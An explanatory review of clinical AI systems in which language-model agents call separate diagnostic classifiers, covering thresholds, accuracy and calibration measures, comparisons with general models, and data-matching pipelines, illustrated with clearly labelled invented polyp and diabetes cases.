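# Language-model agents that delegate clinical classification to separate neural networks: division of labour and accountability

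## The agent, the classifier and the clinician

In some clinical AI systems, a language model coordinates the work but leaves classification to a separate neural network. The language model prepares the patient's data, picks a diagnostic network and drafts advice on care. The network assigns the image or record to a class, such as "pneumonia" or "benign polyp", and a clinician approves, changes or rejects the draft. Research groups have built such systems for chest X-rays, tissue slides, colonoscopy images and tables of patient records. Most of the evidence comes from outside the clinic. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of medical agents and found that they relied mainly on public benchmarks, simulations, stored data and small expert evaluations.

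Splitting the work this way makes it harder to tell who should answer for a mistake. If the classifier assigns the wrong class and the agent bases its advice on it, several parties have contributed to the result.

### Language models, agents and tool calls

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text from what came before. This lets it answer questions, summarise a record or draft a letter to a patient. Many current models also accept images. *Generative AI for Healthcare* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys medical examples such as LLaVA-Med, which answers open-ended questions about biomedical images. But a language model on its own only produces output for someone to read, and cannot open a file or run another program.

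An agent is a language model inside a software loop that turns some of its text into actions. Many medical agents use a loop called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The model reads the current state of the task, writes what to do next, and issues an action. The software adds the result to the text the model reads on the next turn. In MedRAX, a chest X-ray agent (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the loop ends when the model writes a final response, asks the user for more information or runs out of time.

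The action is usually a tool call, a structured request that names another program and gives it an input. In an example from Fallahpour and colleagues, a user asks MedRAX to mark the main disease on an X-ray. The model writes that a diagnosis is needed first, then produces a call containing the name of a chest X-ray classifier and the location of the image file. The classifier returns a list of scores, with effusion (fluid around the lung) at 95% and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) at 86%. The model takes effusion as the most probable disease and calls a second tool to draw a box around it. Its final message to the user reports "clear signs of pleural effusion" and omits atelectasis.

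Developers tell the model which tools exist by describing them in its instructions. In *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025) gave their agent a short description of each tool's purpose, when to use it, and its input and output formats, with no further training. In *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding* (2025), the sample prompt has only one line per tool, such as "Segments lesion ROI", and an instruction to pick a limited number of tools. In *MedOrch*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) divide each tool call into three steps. When the model writes a special marker, the software extracts the query and sends it to the right tool, the tool runs, and the output goes back into the model's working text. The trace is the stored record of this process, including the model's stated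 reasons.

An agent may have very little information when it picks a classifier. It can see which patients the classifier was trained on and how often the classifier is wrong only if a developer included those details in the description.

### From an image to a score, and from a score to a class

An external classifier is a neural network, separate from the language model, that assigns an image or record to one of a fixed set of classes. Kader, Cid-Mejias and colleagues (2023), in *Polyp characterization using deep learning and a publicly accessible polyp video database*, built one for polyps, the growths that doctors look for in the bowel during a colonoscopy. It separates adenomas, which can turn into cancer, from everything else. An image passes through a stack of layers that reduce it to a list of numbers (a feature vector). A further layer turns that list into two values, one for each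 class. Call them *a* for adenoma and *n* for non-adenoma. A function called softmax then converts the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

score for adenoma = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*n*)

The two classes compete, so their scores add up to 1. (The MedRAX scores above do not, because one X-ray can show several diseases at once.)

To turn a score into a class, the developers set an operating threshold, the minimum score that counts as positive. Kader and colleagues set theirs at 0.6, so an image scoring 0.6 or more is classed as an adenoma. Their classifier gives a class for every image, however close the score is to the threshold. Other products give no answer in some cases.

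Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that choosing a threshold is a medical decision and should not be settled by maximising a statistic. For a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, doctors often use a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery. This means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. In general, a threshold *t* means accepting (1 − *t*)/*t* false alarms for each true case. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable range for this surgical decision between 5% and 40%, which corresponds to between nineteen and one and a half false alarms per true case.

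The usual accuracy measures come from a table of counts. The table below uses results from *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2026), which tested a commercial system, GI Genius, at four Danish centres. The table covers polyps of 5 mm or less in the rectum and sigmoid colon, the last stretch of the bowel. Pathologists examined each polyp after removal, and their findings count as the truth.

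| | Pathologist: adenoma | Pathologist: not adenoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: adenoma | 107 (true positives) | 46 (false positives) | 153 |
| Classifier: not adenoma | 8 (false negatives) | 23 (true negatives) | 31 |
| Total | 115 | 69 | 184 |

Sensitivity is the share of adenomas that the classifier identified, which was 107 of 115, or 93%. Specificity is the share of harmless polyps that it correctly labelled "not adenoma", which was 23 of 69, or 33%. Lowering the threshold generally raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. To judge how far to trust the label on the screen, a doctor needs the figures in each row of the table instead. Of the 31 polyps labelled "not adenoma", 8 were adenomas, so that label was wrong about one time in four even though sensitivity was 93%. The American endoscopy society wants the label to be right at least 90% of the time before doctors rely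 on it to leave such polyps in place. The table omits 33 small polyps for which the system gave no prediction.

These figures describe a classifier in a particular setting. In Denmark, Lagström and colleagues found a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 36% for polyps of all sizes. *Real-World Assessment of the Efficacy of Computer-Assisted Diagnosis in Colonoscopy*, a study of GI Genius at one institution in Singapore, found a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 61.7%. Some of the Danish false positives may be laboratory errors, since pathologists sometimes report a tiny polyp as normal tissue, but Lagström and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap with other studies.

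Two further measures, AUROC and calibration, assess the scores themselves. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate two classes, without reference to any threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one adenoma and one harmless polyp in which the adenoma has the higher score. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Kader and colleagues report 0.93 on their larger test set. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the polyps that score 0.7 for adenoma should be adenomas. A classifier can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, though even a patient at extreme risk would then fall below any sensible threshold. A high AUROC therefore does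 not justify a doctor or an agent in reading a score of 0.62 as a 62% chance.

### From computer-aided detection to agents

Diagnostic software is much older than language models; MYCIN, a rule-based program, advised on antibiotics in the 1970s. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* explains that colonoscopy has two kinds of software: computer-aided detection (CADe), which finds a lesion and marks it on the screen, and computer-aided diagnosis (CADx), which characterises it. Fan and colleagues report that deep neural networks reached specialist level on several narrow tasks of this sort between about 2016 and 2020. Those networks now serve as tools for agents to call. The link to language models came in February 2023 with *ChatCAD*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues. Language models of the time could hardly process images, so the group ran each chest X-ray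 through a classifier and a report-writing network, turned the classifier's scores into sentences, and had GPT-3 or ChatGPT revise the report. On 300 X-rays, average sensitivity across five diseases rose from 38% for the report-writing network alone to 78% with GPT-3, but the share of positive findings that were correct fell from 62% to 50%.

ChatCAD is one of four arrangements that are easy to confuse because all four may look to a user like a chat window that accepts medical images. They differ in the source of the classification and in who or what chose that source.

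In the simplest arrangement, the language model reads the image itself, without an external classifier. *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (2026) includes a prompt of this type, which supplies an image and a question and asks for a final answer. A companion prompt adds the output of a segmentation tool, which outlines a structure in the image. The language model still produces the answer, but is instructed to treat this output "as evidence, not as an answer".

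In a fixed pipeline that ends in a language model, such as ChatCAD, the class comes from diagnostic networks that the developers chose in advance. Its successor, *ChatCAD+* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), could handle three kinds of image: chest X-rays, dental X-rays and knee scans. The software compares each new image with a text description of every kind and runs the diagnostic network for the closest match, so a similarity calculation selects the network and the language model plays no part. The language model also receives words instead of numbers. Any score from 0.5 up to 0.9 is given to it as "likely", which removes the difference between a borderline finding and a fairly strong one.

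In the third arrangement, the language model is an agent that chooses which classifier to call, if any. MedRAX and the radiology agent in *EviAgent* (2026) both work this way. In *EviAgent*, a classifier first lists the diseases it detects in a chest X-ray. The agent bases all its later steps on that list, including where to look in the image and what to look up. Shimgekar, Vassef and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI framework for End-to-End Medical Data Inference*, apply the idea to whole data sets, with a polyp classifier among the available models.

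Finally, an agent can build a new classifier from the data. The framework of Shimgekar and colleagues also does this when given a table of patient records, using one method for small tables and another for large ones. *A co-evolving agentic AI system for medical imaging analysis* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes TissueLab, which lets clinicians label cells or regions on a slide and turns those labels into a small classifier within minutes. The paper reports 94.9% accuracy at quantifying tumour cells in colon cancer after 10 to 30 minutes of such feedback. A classifier built this quickly has no published record of errors in other hospitals, and no outside developer is responsible for it.

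### The parties, and an invented case

Any dispute over such a system involves five parties. The agent's developer writes the loop, the instructions and the tool descriptions. The classifier's developer chooses the training data and usually the threshold. The hospital decides whether to install the system and which patients staff may use it on. The clinician approves or rejects the output, and the patient is affected by the result. The two developers often do not know each other. Fallahpour and colleagues took the classifier in MedRAX from a public library built by other researchers, and the language model, GPT-4o, from OpenAI. Shimgekar and colleagues concede that spreading decisions over several agents makes responsibility harder to trace. This affects both accountability (the duty to explain a decision and face the consequences) and liability (the legal obligation to compensate for harm).

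In an invented case, a doctor finds a single 4 mm polyp in the sigmoid colon during a colonoscopy. An agent receives the image, selects a polyp classifier from its list and calls it. The classifier returns "hyperplastic, 0.62". Hyperplastic polyps are common, and small ones in this part of the bowel carry very little cancer risk. The agent drafts a note recommending that the doctor leave the polyp in place and schedule the next colonoscopy in ten years. The doctor reads and approves the note, but the polyp is an adenoma.

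Suppose this classifier has two classes and a softmax output, like the one that Kader and colleagues built. A score of 0.62 for "hyperplastic" then leaves 0.38 for "adenoma", and the two values before the softmax differed by only about 0.5. With an adenoma threshold of 0.6, the label is "hyperplastic", but with a threshold of 0.3, the same score would have produced "adenoma". If the scores were well calibrated, 38 of every 100 polyps with this result would be adenomas, but the note includes none of this information.

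The guidelines prescribe the ten-year interval for the label. *Gastrointestinal Tract Polyp Detection, Tracking, and Surveillance* (Azizian, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the American intervals as ten years after a few small hyperplastic polyps, seven to ten years after one or two small adenomas, and three years after an adenoma of 10 mm or more. European guidance, which *Navigating the Terrain of Post-Polypectomy Surveillance* compares with the American, is less strict, and patients with up to four small, low-risk adenomas return to ordinary screening. For one 4 mm polyp, then, the wrong label barely changes the date of the next examination, but all these intervals assume that the doctor has removed the adenoma.

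In the invented case, the doctor leaves the polyp in place, a strategy that *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* calls "diagnose-and-leave". Azizian and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 5% of adenomas without advanced features ever become cancer, so most such patients would come to no harm. But this patient may be one of the few, and the next examination isn't due for ten years. Under the usual practice that Lagström and colleagues describe, the doctor would have removed the polyp and sent it to a pathologist, who would probably have caught the mistake.

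## Why classification is handed to a separate network

In the invented case, the agent sends the polyp image to a classifier. The language model could have read the image itself instead. The case for calling a separate network rests on four premises:

1. A network trained for the task is more accurate than a general model.
2. Its scores are better calibrated.
3. A hospital can validate it once, at a fixed threshold, and rely on the result from then on.
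4. The agent passes these advantages on to the clinician.

Researchers can test the first three by running different models on the same images. The fourth is a separate question about the agent, which may ignore or distort a classifier's correct answer.

### Accuracy on the same images

*Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (Haupt, Weiß and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest gap. It compared a trained network with three general language models on wrist X-rays from 1,000 children, half of whom had a fracture. The language models received only an instruction, with no examples or further training (a "zero-shot" test). The network, whose design dates from 2015, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.50 to 0.55 for the language models. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 0.5 is chance. GPT-4o reported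 fractures in 428 of the 500 children who had none, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed three quarters of the displaced fractures, in which the broken ends have shifted. All three language models date from 2024 and have long had successors, so these figures are a poor guide to what a hospital could use now.

A broader and more recent study, *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, October 2026), tested four "System 1" models on 86 public tasks with 179,111 cases. A System 1 model takes text, images or both, together with a question that has fixed options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. The name comes from the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive judgement. Such a model has the output of a classifier but the broad training of a language model, and none of the four had been trained for the individual tasks. Clef and Clef-flash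 have weights that anyone can download, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions and TypeSafe AI's Jev 1.14 are proprietary.

The results depended heavily on where the answer was located. The table lists one example task of each kind, with the mean AUROC of the best System 1 model on that task.

| Kind of task | Mean AUROC | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 0.94 | US licensing questions, 0.99 |
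| Understanding a text | 0.93 | Findings stated in chest X-ray reports, 1.00 |
| Clinical judgement from text | 0.83 | Urgency of emergency patients, 0.82 |
| Image type, anatomy and quality | 0.89 | Type of scan, 1.00 |
| Findings on flat images | 0.84 | Melanoma, 0.78 |
| Findings in CT or MRI volumes | 0.69 | Pulmonary embolism, 0.54 |

For 61 tasks, Yang and colleagues could compare the best System 1 model with the best published result on the same data. The model matched or beat that result in 13 of 26 text tasks and 8 of 35 image tasks, with a median shortfall of 0.17 on images. The score for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, was barely above chance. For prostate cancer on MRI, the best model scored 0.59 and radiologists scored 0.86.

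Some of the weakness on CT and MRI comes from how the models receive scans. They accept at most four images per request and no volumes, so the group sent single slices taken 3 to 10 mm apart, and a small clot can lie between two slices. This can't be the whole explanation, because the best model reached 0.90 for bleeding in the brain under the same conditions.

Letting a model reason in writing helped a little. Yang and colleagues compared three of the System 1 models with text-writing models from the same families on 32 tasks. The text-writing models had a balanced accuracy 3 to 5 percentage points higher and took 11 to 76 times as long. The accuracy gap was smaller on images, and only 0.4 points for one pair. Written reasoning therefore seems unlikely to make up the shortfall on scans, at least in models of this size. The group did not test the largest frontier models, which it expects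 to be more accurate on many tasks.

These comparisons favour the trained networks in one respect, because researchers often train and test a network on separate parts of one data set, so the test images come from the same hospitals and scanners as the training images. The wrist network had this advantage. General models may have seen some public test data during training, but Yang and colleagues think this mainly raises scores on text. A hospital that buys a classifier usually has different scanners and patients from those in the training data, so the published gap may shrink there.

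Callaghan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning*, show how much worse a trained model can perform under unfamiliar conditions. The task was to decide whether two scans of the same brain line up, a routine quality check before further analysis. The group trained two small models on pairs of MRI and PET scans, with outlines from the MRI drawn over the PET image, and both eventually passed 98% accuracy. Neither did well when the group tested them on the same kind of pair displayed as a semi-transparent overlay, and one labelled every pair "aligned".

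GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model released in September 2026, had no training for this task. It scored 87.5% on the overlays with only an instruction, and 97.1% after seeing one aligned and one misaligned example. GPT-5.4, released six months earlier, scored 54.8% with only an instruction. GPT-6 Astra still trailed the trained models on the outlines, where its best score was 87.5%. The main test had only 104 cases, the researchers introduced the misalignments themselves, and checking alignment is very different from diagnosing a disease. Even so, general models are improving so quickly that any estimate of the gap between them and trained models may soon be out of date.

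### Recent general models on diagnostic scans

Tests of recent general models on real diagnostic images are scarcer. *Between Accessibility and Reliability* (Gan-Or, Ankol and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the pelvic X-rays of 214 patients with surgically confirmed hip fractures. With no hint that a fracture was present, GPT-5.4 found it and named the correct side in 79% of cases, and Gemini in 80%. Every patient had a fracture, so the study could not measure how often the models would report one in a healthy hip. That rate matters, since GPT-4o found 85% of the wrist fractures but reported fractures just as often in children who had none, which made it no better than chance.

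Both models did much worse on the finer distinctions that guide the choice of operation. When they had to find the fracture themselves, they assigned the correct subtype in 15% to 46% of cases. Gan-Or and colleagues cite a dedicated network that reached about 90% on a related grading task in different patients. Orthopaedic surgeons agree only moderately on these grades, so part of the low score may come from an unclear standard.

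The hip study also gives a reason to delegate that has little to do with how well the models read images. In one run, the researchers gave the models the wrong side for the fracture, and accuracy in identifying the side fell from 91% to 66% for GPT-5.4 and from 98% to 57% for Gemini. The researchers observe that trusting a clinical note may be a sensible policy that fails when the note is wrong. A classifier that receives only the image cannot be misled by the note, so the clinician can use its answer to check the note.

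In pathology, *CaseScope* (2026) tested four proprietary models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and versions of GPT-5.6, on whole cases. The models named the exact disease in 30% to 61% of cases when they had no list of options. When they did have a list, their diagnoses were unstable if its order changed. These results are weak, but they don't show that a trained classifier would have done better on the same cases.

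*A comparative accuracy study of multimodal LLMs, VLM and agent-based framework* (Khovanova, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) did include an agent with a classifier, the chest X-ray system MedRAX described earlier. On 83 X-rays, 38 of which showed lung nodules, MedRAX was right on 71% and the best general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 65%. The difference of five X-rays was not statistically significant. The researchers also chose the cut-off that worked best for MedRAX, which probably overstates its accuracy. All the models date from 2023 to early 2025. The study gives very little support for or against handing classification to a separate network.

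### Where multimodal models lose the answer

In *Lost in the Hype*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 14 open medical models that accept images, looking for a cause of the gap in accuracy. Each model has an image encoder that turns the picture into lists of numbers, a connector that converts those numbers into a form the language model can use, and a language model that writes the answer. The group froze each model and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers at every layer. If a probe can separate benign from malignant tumours at some layer but the written answer is wrong, the necessary information was present and a later step failed to use it.

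The probes pointed to four kinds of loss:

- The encoder may not capture the fine detail that separates the classes.
- The connector may blur some of what the encoder captured, although this mattered least.
- The language model processes the image before the question, and each piece of its input can draw only on earlier pieces. Its internal picture of the image therefore takes no account of what the user wants to know.
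- The written answer may not match the information in the last layer, because the training rewarded fluent text and not the choice of a class.

In the most telling experiment, Zhu and colleagues removed the language model from two of the systems and trained their image encoders alone, as ordinary classifiers. For MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model from Google, accuracy on children's chest X-rays was 70% for the full model after training on the task and 85% for the encoder alone. On breast ultrasound, it was 89% and 93%. The encoder from the other model, ShizhenGPT, also did about 15 points better alone on chest X-rays, but no better on CT. Since the encoder and the images were the same, the difference in accuracy must come from the rest of the system and the way it learns. This is good evidence for the first premise among open models of up to 34 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot test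 proprietary frontier models in this way, so it is unclear whether they have the same losses.

The losses also don't seem inevitable in a model that writes text. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) describes Neuro-VL, a language model with an image encoder, trained on nearly one million brain and nerve imaging studies from routine care. It outperformed frontier general models and specialised medical models at diagnosing and locating abnormalities in complete examinations. The result supports specialised training but weakens the assumption that the specialist has to be a plain classifier. An agent could call Neuro-VL as a tool, much as it calls a polyp network.

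### Evidence in favour of general models

*Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (Xue, Quadri and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on twelve questions about each of 20 wounds. ChatGPT answered 72.5% correctly and Claude 62.1%, while the medical models and one small general model scored between 17.5% and 40%. Claude lost many marks because the graders counted hedged answers as wrong. The results are a good reason to doubt small medical language models, but they provide almost no evidence against using a wound classifier. The medical models were all language models, and the study did not test a trained classifier. Many of the questions were also about treatment, such as the choice of dressing, which a classifier would not answer.

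Results on board examinations are harder to dismiss. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) tested four general models on 327 image-based questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered 85.3% correctly. On the 2025 questions it scored 88%, compared with 65% to 83% for five radiologists who had just passed, though the radiologists reconstructed their answers three months after the examination.

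Gemini 3 Pro also answered 74.3% of the questions correctly with the images removed, so much of its score reflects medical knowledge and clues in the wording. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) makes a similar point about chest X-rays, using text-only language models as controls. The images did contribute something in the Japanese examination. When Miki and colleagues swapped in images from other questions, Gemini's correct answers on the 2025 paper fell from 83 to 65 out of 94, below its score with no images. But a classifier in a clinic has to find a small abnormality, if there is one, in an unselected scan, whereas an examination question offers a short list of diagnoses and a few preselected images.

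### Calibration

The second premise concerns how far a doctor can trust the number that comes with an answer. Both System 1 studies discussed here measure this with the expected calibration error. The researchers sort all answers into ten groups by the probability the model gave its chosen option. In each group *b*, they compare the average probability, conf(*b*), with the share of correct answers, acc(*b*), and then average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers *n* in each group out of *N* in total:

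error = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|

A calibration error of 0 means that stated probabilities match actual accuracy, and an error of 0.2 means that they differ by 20 percentage points on average.

General models are bad at stating their confidence in words or numbers. In the wrist study, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 out of 100 for 99.4% of the images. Haupt and colleagues used the stated confidence of all three language models as a score and got AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.52, so it contained no diagnostic information. Newer models are not obviously better. Gan-Or and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often remained highly confident when they were wrong.

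Models that return probabilities directly do better, even without training for the task. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, Erickson and Salehi (2026) compared Clef with Qwen3.8-27B, the text-writing model that Clef was built from. They restricted Qwen to a single answer letter and read off the probability it gave to each letter. On 100 chest CT scans, with 18 possible findings each, the calibration error was 0.436 for Qwen and 0.072 for Clef. Only 17% of the findings were present, but Qwen answered "yes" to 88% of the questions, compared with 19% for Clef.

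Much of the advantage in calibration may therefore come from the form of the output, and a hospital could get it from a general System 1 model. Calibration is weaker on images, however, where Yang and colleagues report median errors of 0.11 to 0.17, compared with 0.05 to 0.07 on text. Only about 80% of the most confident image answers from GPT-6 Luna Decisions were correct. Setting aside the less confident half of all image answers raised accuracy from 0.66–0.70 to 0.79–0.91, but this would still leave many errors among the answers a clinician had most reason to trust.

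A useless classifier can also have a low calibration error. Erickson and Salehi asked Clef 11 questions about the position of lines and tubes on each of 500 chest X-rays. Its calibration error was 0.025, but it answered "yes" to only 3% of the questions, although the right answer was "yes" for 13%, so it missed most of what was there. A model that always answered "no" with a probability of 87% would have a calibration error of zero on these X-rays and would never find anything.

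Researchers have examined the calibration of trained networks less than the premise suggests. Haupt and colleagues describe their network's calibration as broadly consistent, but half of the children in their test had fractures. In an emergency department where fractures are less common, the same scores would tend to overstate the risk. The meaning of the 0.62 in the invented case likewise depends on how common adenomas are among the small polyps that this hospital's doctors find.

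### Validation at a fixed threshold

The third premise is partly about stability. A conventional classifier is a file of fixed numbers and normally gives the same image the same score. General models' answers vary more from run to run. Gan-Or and colleagues ran 25 of the hip X-rays through each model five times. GPT-5.4 gave identical answers all five times for 21 of the X-rays, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for only 10.

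The supplier of a proprietary model can also withdraw it. Miki and colleagues wanted to repeat part of their examination in January 2026 but could not include Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google had discontinued the version they had used, which was less than a year old. A hospital that had spent months validating that version would have had to start again. This is a reason to use a model that the hospital can keep and freeze, including a general model with open weights. Yang and colleagues ran Clef on their own computer and found that their copy agreed with the hosted version on 99.7% of answers about chest X-ray reports.

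There is much less support for the claim that a hospital needs to validate a classifier only once. The specificity of GI Genius differed widely between Denmark and Singapore, and the alignment models' performance fell from near-perfect to poor when only the style of the picture changed. A classifier's threshold can also be badly wrong even when its scores rank patients well. Erickson and Salehi asked five models to grade motion blur in 436 brain MRI scans. MedGemma 1.5 ranked the scans best, with an AUROC of 0.82, but it labelled 93% of them "severe", although experts had given that grade to fewer than half. Erickson and Salehi conclude that such models need calibration on local data and that rare findings need their own thresholds.

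One reason to use a separate classifier is that a hospital can validate a frozen version of it on its own patients. The result holds until the patients, the equipment or the software changes. Regulatory clearance also applies to a specific product and use, but it does not replace this local validation.

### Tasks that still favour delegation

The case for a trained network is strongest for findings in CT and MRI volumes, because the general System 1 models performed close to chance on several of them. The case is probably also strong for fine grading that decides treatment, such as identifying hip fracture subtypes, although the newest frontier models could change that quickly. Delegation also makes sense wherever staff act on scores above a set threshold, because they need a stable score with a measured error rate.

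Speed and privacy can favour a separate network even when accuracy is equal. System 1 models took about 0.4 seconds per request, while related models that generate text took a median of 5 to 30 seconds, a difference that matters during a colonoscopy. Hospitals can also run small models on their own machines, whereas using the frontier models requires sending patient data to an outside company, as Callaghan and colleagues point out.

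The argument for a separate network is weak for tasks that general models already do well, such as extracting findings from a written report and recognising the type of scan or the part of the body it shows. General models may soon be good at checking image alignment too. Some decisions are better made without a neural network. Yang and colleagues note that a simple points-based rule classified genetic variants with an accuracy of 0.95, against 0.73 for the best System 1 model.

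Classifying the polyp in the invented case looks like a good task to delegate, since it requires a choice between two classes from a flat image and the doctor needs a score to act on. The evidence is indirect, because none of the 86 tasks in the System 1 study concerns polyps. Even a network that outperforms every general model may not meet the standard for leaving small polyps in place, a standard that GI Genius did not meet in Denmark.

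## Preparing the data and matching it to a model

Published accuracy figures for classifiers come from data that researchers have already cleaned and formatted. In a hospital, a person or a program has to do this for every new upload and then find a classifier that fits the data. Shimgekar and colleagues give the whole job to a chain of seven agents, each working on the output of the ones before it.

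Shimgekar and colleagues describe the steps in enough detail to show where errors can enter, but they do not show that the chain works. They ran it on public data about falls, palliative care and colon polyps and report no quantitative evaluation, so the paper gives neither the accuracy of any classifier nor how often the agents chose a suitable one. They acknowledge this gap alongside their warning about tracing responsibility.

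### From a file to a list of column names

The file-detection agent identifies what the user has uploaded with Magika, a neural network that recognises a file's format from its contents. If the upload is a ZIP archive, the agent opens every folder inside and lists the formats it finds. Later agents treat tables and images differently.

The anonymisation agent then sends the data to a Google cloud service that searches for names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, dates of birth and similar details. It replaces these with asterisks in tables and covers identifying text in images with black rectangles. Identifiable data therefore leaves the hospital before it is anonymised. Shimgekar and colleagues point out that this may break the law where patient data must stay on site.

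Masking has another possible side effect, which they do not discuss. The agent keeps the column and its name but removes the contents, so if a table gives each patient's date of birth but not their age, later steps cannot calculate the age.

The feature-extraction agent produces a short description of the data for choosing a model. For a table, this is just the list of column names. For images, it is the type of scan and the suspected disease.

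### Matching columns by the meaning of their names

The matching agent compares this description with a database of models. Each entry for tabular data lists the columns a model requires. One entry, for predicting anxiety in palliative care, lists columns including age, gender, living situation and ECOG (a scale of how well a cancer patient copes with daily life). A hospital may call the same columns "pt_age" or "lives_with", so comparing names letter by letter would fail. The agent therefore turns every name into a vector of 768 numbers and compares the vectors.

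The vectors come from SapBERT, a small language model that Liu, Shareghi and colleagues introduced in *Self-Alignment Pretraining for Biomedical Entity Representations* (2020). They trained it on more than 4 million medical concepts and 10 million names for them. Training adjusts the network so that names for the same concept get similar vectors and names for different concepts get dissimilar ones. "Hydroxychloroquine", "HCQ" and the brand name "Plaquenil" should therefore get similar vectors, although they share few letters. Most pairs of names are easy to tell apart, so the training concentrates on those that the network still gets wrong.

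The agent measures how close two vectors *u* and *v* are by their cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them and not on their length:

similarity = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*₇₆₈*v*₇₆₈) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

Here |*u*| is the length of *u*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0.

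A model is eligible only if each column it requires matches a different uploaded column with a similarity above 0.6. The threshold applies to each column rather than to the average because a classifier takes a fixed set of inputs, and one unmatched column leaves an input with no data. The agent works through the required columns and picks the best remaining match for each, a "greedy" method that can reject a usable model. Suppose a model needs columns A and B, and the upload has X and Y. A matches X at 0.80 and Y at 0.75, while B matches X at 0.70 and Y at 0.40. The agent matches A with X, which leaves only Y for B, and their similarity is below the threshold. Matching A with Y and B with X would have satisfied the rule.

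If several models are eligible, a language model picks one based on their written descriptions. The agent then drops every column that the chosen model doesn't need.

Shimgekar and colleagues say that they set the 0.6 threshold empirically but give no data for it. Liu and colleagues' tests of SapBERT offer little guidance, because they matched each name to the nearest concept and set no minimum similarity. Without training on the test data sets, SapBERT matched 92% of names to the correct concept in one set of scientific texts and 66% in a set of social media posts. Hospital column names, with their abbreviations and underscores, don't closely resemble the names in either set. Shimgekar and colleagues concede that the matching fails when names are ambiguous or non-standard.

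### Correct names, wrong units

A more dangerous failure can occur even when the matching works as intended. SapBERT receives only a column's name, so the similarity score does not reflect the column's values.

In this invented example, a classifier estimates the probability of diabetes from three columns. Its developers trained it on American data, which recorded glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). A European hospital uploads a table with glucose in millimoles per litre (mmol/L). The similarities below are also invented.

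| Required column | Uploaded column | Similarity | Patient's value | Unit the classifier assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| age | patient_age | 0.93 | 58 years | years |
| body mass index | bmi | 0.90 | 31 kg/m² | kg/m² |
| fasting glucose | glucose_fasting | 0.95 | 11 mmol/L | mg/dL |

All three similarities are far above 0.6, so the model is eligible. Suppose it computes

*z* = −9 + 0.03 × age + 0.05 × body mass index + 0.05 × glucose

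and turns *z* into a probability with 1 / (1 + e^−*z*). A glucose level of 11 mmol/L equals about 198 mg/dL. With the correct value, *z* is 4.19 and the probability of diabetes is 98.5%. But the classifier receives the number 11 and treats it as 11 mg/dL, so *z* is −5.16 and the probability is 0.6%. No program reports an error, because 11 is a valid number. The doctor sees a confident "no diabetes" for a patient whose glucose is well into the diabetic range. The hospital recorded its data correctly and the classifier works as documented, so it isn't obvious who should answer for the mistake.

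Inconsistent units are common in real records. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* (Naliyatthaliyazchayil, 2026) examined 6.34 billion laboratory results from about 10 million American cancer patients. Only 73.1% had the expected unit for the test, and 7.3% had no unit at all. The other 26.9% were not all mistakes, because some used a different but valid unit. But if a classifier receives only the numbers, a valid but unexpected unit does as much damage as a wrong one.

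To correct the data, the study compared each result with a plausible range for the test and unit. For blood glucose, this range is 40 to 400 mg/dL, so a value of 11 would fail. After corrections, 99.7% of the results had the expected unit. This shows that the data follow the study's own rules, but nobody checked the corrected values against the original laboratory reports. When two possible corrections both gave a plausible value, the program chose the one closer to the median. This is sensible for research data but least reliable for patients with extreme results, who are often the sickest.

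Shimgekar and colleagues could easily add such a check. Their preprocessing agent already records the minimum and maximum of every column, but uses these figures only to work out the column's data type. *CMEO*, a scheme for comparing variables across clinical studies, records separately whether two variables refer to the same thing and whether two units are compatible, and a matching agent needs both pieces of information.

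### Choosing an image model is already a diagnosis

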